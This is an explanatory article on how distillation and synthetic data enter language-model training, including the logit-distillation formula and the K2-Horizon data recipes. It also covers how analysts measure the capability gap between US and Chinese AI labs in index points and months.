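# Synthetic data, distillation and the AI capability gaps between labs and countries

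## What distillation and synthetic data are, and where they enter training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers used to train these models mainly on text that people wrote, but now add large amounts of text that other models wrote. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Synthetic data is the broader term for any training data that a model wrote, rewrote, graded or filtered. A developer can use its own models or someone else's for either.

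The best-known US developers are OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). They keep their strongest models closed, so customers can use them only through an app or a paid programming interface (API). Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, counts four substantive providers in that market. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), MiniMax and Alibaba (Qwen). Many of their models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the parameters. Some US companies also release open-weight models, including OpenAI (GPT-OSS) and the chipmaker NVIDIA (Nemotron).

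Closed developers disclose little about their training data. In September 2026 Anthropic listed "synthetic data generated by other models" among the sources for Claude Fable 5.1, without naming the models or giving the amounts. Numbers have to come from open projects. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, documents six models in unusual detail, and much of what follows relies on it.

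### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing power. An untrained model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, code, books and papers. Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and about 10 trillion tokens of the project's pre-training data were synthetic. The team did not check most of the synthetic data, either by comparing the maths solutions with reference answers or by running the generated code. The team argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, so discarding it would do more harm than good.

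Mid-training continues next-token training on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of data, with much longer documents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this stage typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens and prepares the model for reinforcement learning by instilling habits such as checking its own work and backtracking. Some models use far more data, such as the K2-Horizon flagship, which used about 1.9 trillion tokens.

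Even a small amount of model-written data can matter in mid-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA recipe built mostly from natural software data, such as code repositories and records of proposed changes. Only 10 to 15 percent of the mix is agent traces, which are logs of a model working through a task with tools, and some of these come from earlier teacher models. The team mid-trained a 30-billion-parameter model once with the traces and once without, then gave both versions identical further training. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the model scored 59.7 percent with no mid-training, 60.5 percent with mid-training but no traces, and 63.5 percent with the traces included. Most of the gain therefore came from the small synthetic share, at least on this model and benchmark.

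In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers, which can be a good reply to a question or a whole session of an agent completing a job. Singhal and colleagues describe SFT data as mostly synthetic. When people talk about distillation, they usually mean this stage, because a teacher's answers can be used directly as the examples. The amount of SFT data varies widely between projects. The open model Olmo 3 had an SFT dataset of 20 billion tokens, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, whereas the K2-Horizon flagship trained on 330 billion. For SFT, the K2 team switched to newer and stronger teachers, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and reports that this improved the model.

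In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Either way, the student learns from text it generated itself. Interconnects stresses that generating these attempts takes most of the computing and that another model's text cannot replace them. A teacher can still supply the tasks and the scoring. The K2 team used models to turn code changes from GitHub into about 64,000 working test environments, and trained on the 38,000 it rated highest.

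SFT commonly comes before reinforcement learning. The K2-Horizon flagship reversed this order. Separate experts were trained by reinforcement learning and merged, and SFT was then used to fill gaps. *It's All Training* (2026) combines pre-, mid- and post-training into a single stage, using a fully synthetic corpus built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. This suggests that the boundaries between stages are partly convention, but the project's largest model has 13 billion parameters, so it doesn't prove that the approach works for frontier models.

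### Logit distillation

The word "distillation" comes from a narrower technique. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one that took less compute to run. They credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea.

Their starting point was that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers carry information. A network that recognises images gives a photo of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, and a far smaller one of being a carrot. A student trained on all of the teacher's probabilities can learn which categories resemble each other, which it couldn't learn from the correct label "BMW" alone.

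A network first computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible output. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so small probabilities become large enough to influence training. Both networks use the same high temperature during distillation, and the student uses $T = 1$ afterwards.

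The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is a weighted average of two parts. One measures how far the student is from the teacher's softened probabilities. The other measures how far it is from the correct answer. With $p$ for the teacher, $q$ for the student, $w$ for the weight on the correct answer $c$, and a superscript for the temperature, it comes to:

$$L = -(1-w)\,T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)} \;-\; w \log q_c^{(1)}$$

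Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a low $w$. The factor $T^2$ compensates for softening, which shrinks the training signal by about that much. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two parts.

Suppose a language model is completing "The capital of Australia is" and has only three tokens to choose from. The logits here are invented.

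| Next token | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 3 | Student's logit | Student, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.950 | 0.665 | 6 | 0.691 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.047 | 0.245 | 1.5 | 0.154 |
| banana | 0 | 0.002 | 0.090 | 1.5 | 0.154 |

At $T = 1$ this student already gives Canberra a probability of 0.978, so the correct-answer part of the loss is only 0.022 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.978). Reducing this part lowers the probabilities of Sydney and banana slightly, by equal amounts. The soft part is 0.871, and would be 0.832 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Reducing it raises Sydney's probability and lowers banana's. With $w = 0.1$ the total loss is 0.9 × 9 × 0.871 + 0.1 × 0.022, or about 7.06, and nearly all of the training signal comes from the teacher.

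In the original experiments, a small network trained alone made 146 errors on the test images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It made 74 when it was also trained to match a large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20, and the large network made 67. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected one bias setting, it still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, having learned about them only from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

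### Why customers of an API train on text

Logit distillation of a language model requires the teacher's probability for every token in its vocabulary, at every position in the text. For most of the K2-Horizon models, that would be 250,624 numbers per position. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can obtain all of these numbers directly. In its basic form, logit distillation also requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens.

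An API customer gets text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returns up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. A page for the company's Java library, *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, mentions the top 20. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that support for such options differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. Interconnects concludes that the technical form of distillation is not possible through an API. That is right for the full distribution, but it may be slightly too strong where a provider returns the top 20 tokens, since those often hold most of the probability.

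The remaining option is to collect the teacher's text and train on it. People also call this distillation, and the term has a precedent in Kim and Rush's *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), which set out the method for machine translation. A trained teacher translates the training sentences, and the student then trains on those translations as if they were the correct ones. The teacher's single best translation stands in for its whole distribution over possible translations. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) still lists this and matching token probabilities as the two standard families of distillation in machine translation.

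Training on a teacher's text approximates training on its logits. If the teacher in the example answered 1,000 times at $T = 1$, it would write Canberra about 950 times, Sydney 47 times and banana twice, so a student trained on enough of these answers would move towards the teacher's probabilities. But it would take a hundred or more answers to show reliably that Sydney is more probable than banana, and tens of thousands to measure banana's probability to within about 10 percent, whereas the logits give both at once. When answers are thousands of tokens long, nobody can sample anything close to the full distribution, so text provides much less information per token than logits do.

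Training on text alone can still be good enough. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a set of small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text from its reasoning model R1, although it owned R1 and could have used the logits. In an intermediate form, on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher scores each token. Labs use this mostly with teachers they control. From here on, "distillation" means training on text unless stated otherwise.

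### Four uses of a teacher

The most familiar way to make synthetic data is to have a model write answers. The K2 team had two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, solve about 250 million maths problems and write out their reasoning. The Qwen model produced 800 billion tokens and GPT-OSS produced 424 billion.

A teacher model can also write the tasks. The K2 team had no comparable stock of programming problems, and a model that is asked for one problem after another tends to repeat itself. So the team prompted GPT-OSS-120B each time with a different combination of an algorithm, a snippet of real code, and settings for difficulty and style, and collected 259 million tasks. Some of the teacher's stock phrases also appeared in the tasks, and the team had to remove "Good luck!" from the end of 73 percent of them.

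Much synthetic data starts from text that already exists. In the K2 project, a model turned finished maths solutions into study guides (566 billion tokens) and dialogues (1.5 trillion), more than the solutions themselves contained. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) treats rewriting as a way round a shortage of natural text. It uses reinforcement learning to train the rewriting model to stay faithful to the source while producing text that covers what the student hasn't yet learned. A model can also determine what the student trains on by scoring and filtering documents, without writing any of them. The K2 team used GPT-OSS-120B to score GitHub code changes on eight dimensions, then turned the better ones into tasks.

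Grading is the easiest use of a teacher model to overlook. *RepoEviAgent* (2026), a project on answering questions about code, used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to make four attempts at each task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to check them against a list of requirements. Only attempts that met every essential requirement became training data. The student model was therefore trained on text that Claude had selected but not written. A grader has even more influence in reinforcement learning, because its score is the reward. The amount of text copied from a teacher is therefore a poor measure of how much the teacher contributed to the student.

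### Two opposed effects on the gap

A lab can use unreleased models, which outsiders cannot query, as teachers. Interconnects says that frontier labs keep internal-only models for generating synthetic data. It attributes much of Claude Sonnet's past lead over Opus, Anthropic's larger model, to distillation from internal versions of Opus. If each generation of private models helps make the data for the next, the leading lab could keep widening its advantage.

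Once a lab sells access to a model, though, trailing labs can train their own models on its outputs, which narrows the gap to the extent that it works. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to do this with Claude, and argues that distillation lets a competitor acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. Interconnects adds that a company short of chips can get more computing power by paying for an API. It also cautions that training on a teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

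Both effects can operate at once, even on the same two companies. Which is larger depends partly on how far a lab's private teacher models are ahead of the models it sells.

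## How capability gaps are measured in points and in months

Analysts need a scale that covers both old and new models to measure how far one lab or country trails another. A single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score) works only for a while, because models all score near zero when it is too hard for them and near 100 percent when it is too easy. Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks into an index and measure the gap between models in points. They can then convert that gap into months by finding how long ago the leader had the follower's current score.

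Both steps involve choices that greatly affect the result. Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. One analyst estimated that it trailed the best US models by 1.2 to 6.1 months, depending on the index and the method.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale. The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

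Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as models get better.

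ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. In the scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, Kimi K3 has an ECI of 157.3, which is 11.9 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 11.9 by the slope gives 2.5, which the formula converts to an expected score of 92 percent. Claude Fable 5, with an ECI of 162.5, should get 97 percent. WeirdML, a test of machine learning on unusual data, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the two models should get 72 and 80 percent. The same lead of about 5 ECI points therefore corresponds to 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 8 on WeirdML.

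Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the observed scores. It uses only benchmark scores for this, not release dates, developers or computing power. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to get an ECI. Epoch also publishes a 90 percent credible interval for each model, which for Kimi K3 is 154.7 to 159.7.

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Doubling them all and halving the slopes would also change nothing. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch says that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the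 METR time horizon, the length of the tasks (in human working time) that a model completes half the time.

Scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI refits its whole statistical model when new results arrive. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6 points in the data behind Epoch's May 2026 analysis of open-weight models, but 154.6 in September. That two-point drop is large compared with the gap between countries, which is often between 3 and 10 points.

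### The weighted average of Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, takes a simpler approach. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of a model's scores on a chosen set of tests. The set had nine tests when Artificial Analysis (2026) evaluated Kimi K3 in July.

Unlike an average of test scores, even a weighted one, the ECI counts equal percentage-point gains on the same test differently. On ARC-AGI, going from 50 to 55 percent corresponds to about 1 ECI point, and going from 90 to 95 percent to about 3.6. The ECI also has no maximum. An average cannot exceed 100, so the scores of strong models bunch together as the tests get easy for them.

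The weights are also a matter of judgement. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the index, and argues that the index measures everyday usefulness more than general capability. That seems fair, though most customers mainly want to know about everyday usefulness.

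ECI scores for different models can be based on different benchmarks, and some of the results come from the developers, who may pick the flattering ones. Epoch tries to offset this with its own test runs and independent leaderboards.

### Turning points into months

The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader reached the follower's present level, and the forward-looking gap is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. People who quote a lag usually mean the backward-looking gap, because the forward-looking one is a forecast.

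Irregular releases complicate even the backward-looking gap. Labs release models every few weeks or months, and a follower's new model almost never exactly matches the score of an earlier model from the leader. An analyst can count from the leader's first model above the follower's score, which makes the lag too short, or from its last model below that score, which makes it too long. An analyst can also fit a smooth trend through each side's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the trends.

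For Kimi K3, scaling01 used all three, on two indices:

| Index | First US model above Kimi K3 | Last US leader below it | Fitted trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5, 1.2 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.8, 1.6 months earlier | 2.9 months |
| ECI (estimated) | GPT-5.4 Pro, 4.4 months earlier | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5.3 months earlier | 6.1 months |

Interpolating between the two neighbouring models put Kimi K3's lag at about 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 5.3 months on the ECI. scaling01 prefers the fitted trends because they are less sensitive to individual releases, but concedes that they can hide a real break. If Kimi K3 was such a break, the trend figures overstate its lag.

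Epoch had not yet scored Kimi K3, so scaling01 estimated its ECI. Converting the Artificial Analysis score gave 158.3. A direct calculation from the first few benchmark results gave 155.5, which scaling01 expected to be more accurate and used in the table. Epoch's September score of 157.3 was closer to the converted score. That falls between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is unchanged, but interpolation now gives about 4.9 months.

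The range doesn't include the uncertainty in the score. If Kimi K3's true ECI were at the bottom of its credible interval, the first US model to score above it would be GPT-5.2 Pro, released 7.1 months earlier. If it were at the top, that model would be GPT-5.5 Pro, released 2.8 months earlier. This check is rough because the US scores are also uncertain, but it suggests that a one-month difference means little.

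The gap in months can depend heavily on which neighbouring model the analyst counts from. DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025 with an ECI of 139.7. OpenAI's o1, at 142.7, had come out 34 days earlier, and o1-mini, at 136.6, 130 days earlier. R1 was therefore about one month behind counting from o1, or about four months behind counting from o1-mini.

The forward-looking gap equals the backward-looking one only if both sides improve at the same steady rate. If the follower improves more slowly, the forward-looking gap is longer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, and scaling01 estimated that Moonshot was improving by 13.8 points a year, so catching up would take about 4.5 months. Moonshot took less than four months on a different Artificial Analysis measure, where Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored above Fable 5. The forward-looking gap is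 longer for stronger models with restricted access, and scaling01 estimates it at roughly 9 to 11 months for Claude Mythos Preview, counted from that model's announcement.

### The gap in points since 2023

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States. The table uses the September 2026 scores to compare each country's best model on selected dates.

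| Date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2023 | GPT-4 (126.2) | ChatGLM2-6B (98.2) | 28.0 |
| 2 November 2023 | GPT-4 (126.2) | Yi-34B (117.0) | 9.2 |
| 7 May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (127.6) | DeepSeek-V2 (124.6) | 3.0 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 (142.7) | Qwen2.5-72B (129.1) | 13.6 |
| 20 January 2025 | o1 (142.7) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 3.0 |
| 25 July 2025 | o3-pro (147.5) | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (144.8) | 2.7 |
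| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | Kimi K2 Thinking (146.1) | 7.0 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | 10.7 |
| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 5.2 |

Chinese developers closed most of the original gap in 2023 and early 2024. Since then it has widened with strong US releases and narrowed with strong Chinese ones. It reached 13.6 points after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-V3 cut it to 9.6 at the end of December 2024, and R1 cut it to 3.0 less than a month later. The gap then stayed between roughly 3 and 9 points through the end of 2025, and was between 5 and 11 in the first eight months of 2026. The scores therefore don't show China catching up steadily since R1.

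The gap has probably widened again since the summer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Kimi K3 is at 157, so the US lead is about 9 points, though this comparison leaves out Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) notes that two newer US models have since taken the top of the index.

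The number of months that a point represents has also changed over time. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by about 14 a year since. A 3-point gap therefore represented about six months in May 2024 but about two and a half in July 2025. The 10.7-point gap in April 2026 represents about nine months at the newer pace.

Published histories of the gap can differ from this table even when they use the same index. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the US think tank SCSP, uses an Epoch chart to estimate the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The January figure matches the table, but the November figure is 2 points higher, probably because Epoch has since refitted its scores. At the end of 2025, Epoch scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and the best Chinese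 model, Qwen3-Max, at 145.3, a gap of 8.7 points. The September 2023 figure depends more on the exact day. On the current scores, the gap fell from about 24 points at the start of that month to less than 14 by the end, mostly because the Chinese model InternLM-20B came out on the 18th.

### Published lags in months

The most widely quoted figure for the gap between the US and China is Epoch AI's average lag of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Its data run to December 2025, so it doesn't cover Kimi K3. The longest lags are measured from the release of GPT-4 and are sensitive to small revisions in the scores. On the September 2026 scores, DeepSeek-V2 came within 1.6 points of GPT-4 after 14 months, but the first Chinese model to pass it was Qwen2.5-72B, after 18 months.

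Most other series track open-weight models, regardless of country. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May figure covers models since January 2026 and comes with an average gap of 8 points, which suggests a longer lag than four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months, and Epoch AI compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Part of the explanation may be that a lag counted from the first closed model to score above the open one is a minimum, whereas the gap in points compares the open model with the current leader.

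Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also measures the lag from the first closed model that matched or beat the open one. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index because the tests in Artificial Analysis's main index change between versions. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points and the best closed one, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The first closed model to reach Kimi's level, Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

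Two institutions have measured the lag in hacking and other cybersecurity skills, which bears directly on safety. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Epoch built a separate cyber version of the ECI and found that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that scored highest on it, lagged by six to seven months.

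| Source | Date | Follower | Skill or index | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models | General capability | About 3 on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models since January 2026 | ECI | 4 on average |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
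| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI (estimated) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| UK AI Security Institute, in Semafor | August 2026 | Open-weight models | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 |
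| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 5.8 |

### Why the numbers disagree

Much of the disagreement about the size of the gap comes from testing different skills. On a test of office work with private files, Kimi K3 was rated 1543, second only to Claude Fable 5 at 1574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). If the ratings work like those in chess, Kimi K3 would win about 46 percent of direct comparisons with Claude Fable 5. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old, a gap of more than half a year.

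US models have uneven profiles too. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 points in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167, so an index based only on software would put a different company in the lead.

Whoever chooses the benchmarks has a lot of influence over the result. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested long documents, cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

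Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October 2026. The new version added real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more private tests, according to the entrepreneur 祁 (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are US models ahead again?"). Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world on the old version to 12th on the new one, where it scored 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. No Chinese model ranked in the top ten. Recent US releases may account for some of Kimi's drop, but 祁 attributes it mainly to the new tests and argues that they revealed a gap that the old ones did not show.

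That is plausible, since developers can't tune a model to tests they haven't seen. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that open-weight developers optimise harder for benchmarks, which would make the usual estimates of the gaps too small. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi likewise thinks the model does better on benchmarks than in practice, and notes that its preliminary ECI was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. But the revision changed both the kind of task and its secrecy, so we can't tell which change caused the fall in the ranking. US labs may have a larger lead in long, difficult agent work.

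The rank also exaggerates the change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have several models on the list, so Moonshot, Kimi's developer, could be fourth among companies while its model was 12th. Scores from before and after the revision aren't comparable. For example, Kimi K3 scored 57 in July and its successor scored 47 in December, though nobody suggests that Moonshot's models got worse.

Some measures show almost no gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report said that the gap between US and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top US model ahead by 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). On the ECI, the US lead that month peaked at 10.3 points, one of the largest since R1. A percentage is a poor way to express such a lead because it depends on where the scale starts. The 10.3 points are 7 percent of the Chinese score, but the percentage would differ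 if Epoch had assigned other values to its two reference models.

Commentators also cause confusion by using "open-weight" and "Chinese" almost interchangeably. The best open-weight models are usually Chinese, but Alibaba has sold some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an API. A series on open-weight models leaves those out, which can make China look further behind than it is. It also includes US models such as Ergo, which was about three months behind the best Chinese one. The four-month gap for open-weight models and the seven-month gap for China also cover different periods, so the difference between them is weak evidence about either group.

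Finally, the measured lag depends on which dates are used. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3 is 95 days behind, using the date its weights became public, whereas scaling01 uses the announcement date. A lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, with the same score. China's estimated lag is therefore smallest just after a Chinese release and largest just before the next one.

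All of these series use public release dates, but labs have their models for some time before release. If US companies hold models back longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap between the labs is larger than the published lags.

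## Gaps between countries compared with steps between one lab's model generations

The gap between the United States and China is about two generation steps, where a step is the difference in score between one flagship model and the next from the same lab. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the best US model was 5.2 ECI points ahead of it. The median step at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over the preceding year was 2.8 points. In April, the gap was 10.7 points, or nearly four steps. These gaps are between a fifth and two thirds of the difference between whole version numbers, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5.

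### Epoch AI's two comparisons

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about 7 points behind the frontier on average, and likened this gap to the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. In May 2026, it put the average gap at 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11, and likened it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both figures cover open-weight models. Most of the best of these were Chinese, but not all, so the figures are only a rough guide to the gap between countries.

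A gap of 7 or 8 points was one step in the first comparison and about five in the second. GPT-5 was OpenAI's next flagship after o3 and came out 3.7 months later. GPT-5.5 came out 8.5 months after GPT-5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 in between.

The first comparison was loose even at the time. Epoch AI's October scores were 144.2 for o3 and 150.0 for GPT-5, a step of 5.8 points. The step was smaller still in later versions of the index: 3.2 points in December 2025, 2.7 in May 2026 and 2.9 in September 2026. GPT-5 is at 150 by definition, so only o3's score changed. One likely reason is that the October version scored each effort setting (roughly, how long a model reasons before it answers) separately, whereas later versions give each model a single score. In the October version, GPT-5 scored lower at high effort (148.5) than at medium effort (150.0).

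For this reason, a gap from one version of the index shouldn't be divided by a step from another. The 5.2-point gap of July 2026 equals 0.9 steps if the October 2025 figure is used for the step from o3 to GPT-5, but 1.8 steps if the September 2026 figure is used.

### Steps at the end of 2025

The table below uses only the scores that Epoch AI published with data to December 2025. The last column is the country gap divided by the step.

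| Comparison | Points | Months | Steps in the country gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Country gap:** Qwen3-Max (145.3) to Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | 8.7 | 8.5 | |
| GPT-4 (125.8) to GPT-5 (150.0) | 24.2 | 28.8 | 0.4 |
| o3 (146.8) to GPT-5 (150.0) | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 (150.0) to GPT-5.2 (152.0) | 2.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (143.8) to Opus 4.5 (149.9) | 6.1 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (146.2) to Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | 7.8 | 5.5 | 1.1 |

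The country gap in months is the time from the release of o3, the first US model to score above Qwen3-Max, to the end of the year. For one lab's model generations, the months are the time between releases.

The gap between countries equals anywhere from about one to more than four steps between a lab's model generations, depending on the lab. Google had just made a large jump with Gemini 3 Pro, while OpenAI was releasing smaller updates more often.

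The scores are also uncertain. The 90 percent interval for Qwen3-Max is wide, from 139.8 to 153.2, and overlaps the interval for Gemini 3 Pro (151.5 to 159.4). Kimi K2 Thinking is a safer choice to represent China, because it had almost the same score (145.1) and a much narrower interval (142.8 to 147.0). The size of the gap has been more stable than the ranking of the models. On the September 2026 scores, the gap at the end of 2025 is 8.6 points, but the leaders at that date have changed to GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2.

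### Steps in the year to July 2026

The scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026 are the newest complete set. The next table starts with the flagships that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and follows each lab's main line of models from there. It leaves out GPT-5.3 Codex, which is a coding model, and OpenAI's more expensive Pro versions. Brackets show 90 percent intervals, which GPT-5 lacks because its score is fixed.

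| Comparison | Earlier or lower score | Later or higher score | Points | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Country gap:** Kimi K3 to Claude Fable 5 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 150.0 | 149.6 (148.6–150.8) | −0.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 149.6 (148.6–150.8) | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) | 3.2 | 2.8 |
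| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | 144.4 (142.3–146.2) | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | 155.9 (154.1–157.7) | 1.0 | 2.3 |
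| Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 155.9 (154.1–157.7) | 157.7 (155.6–159.8) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 157.7 (155.6–159.8) | 161.6 (158.9–164.7) | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 145.8 (144.1–147.6) | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) | 1.6 | 3.1 |

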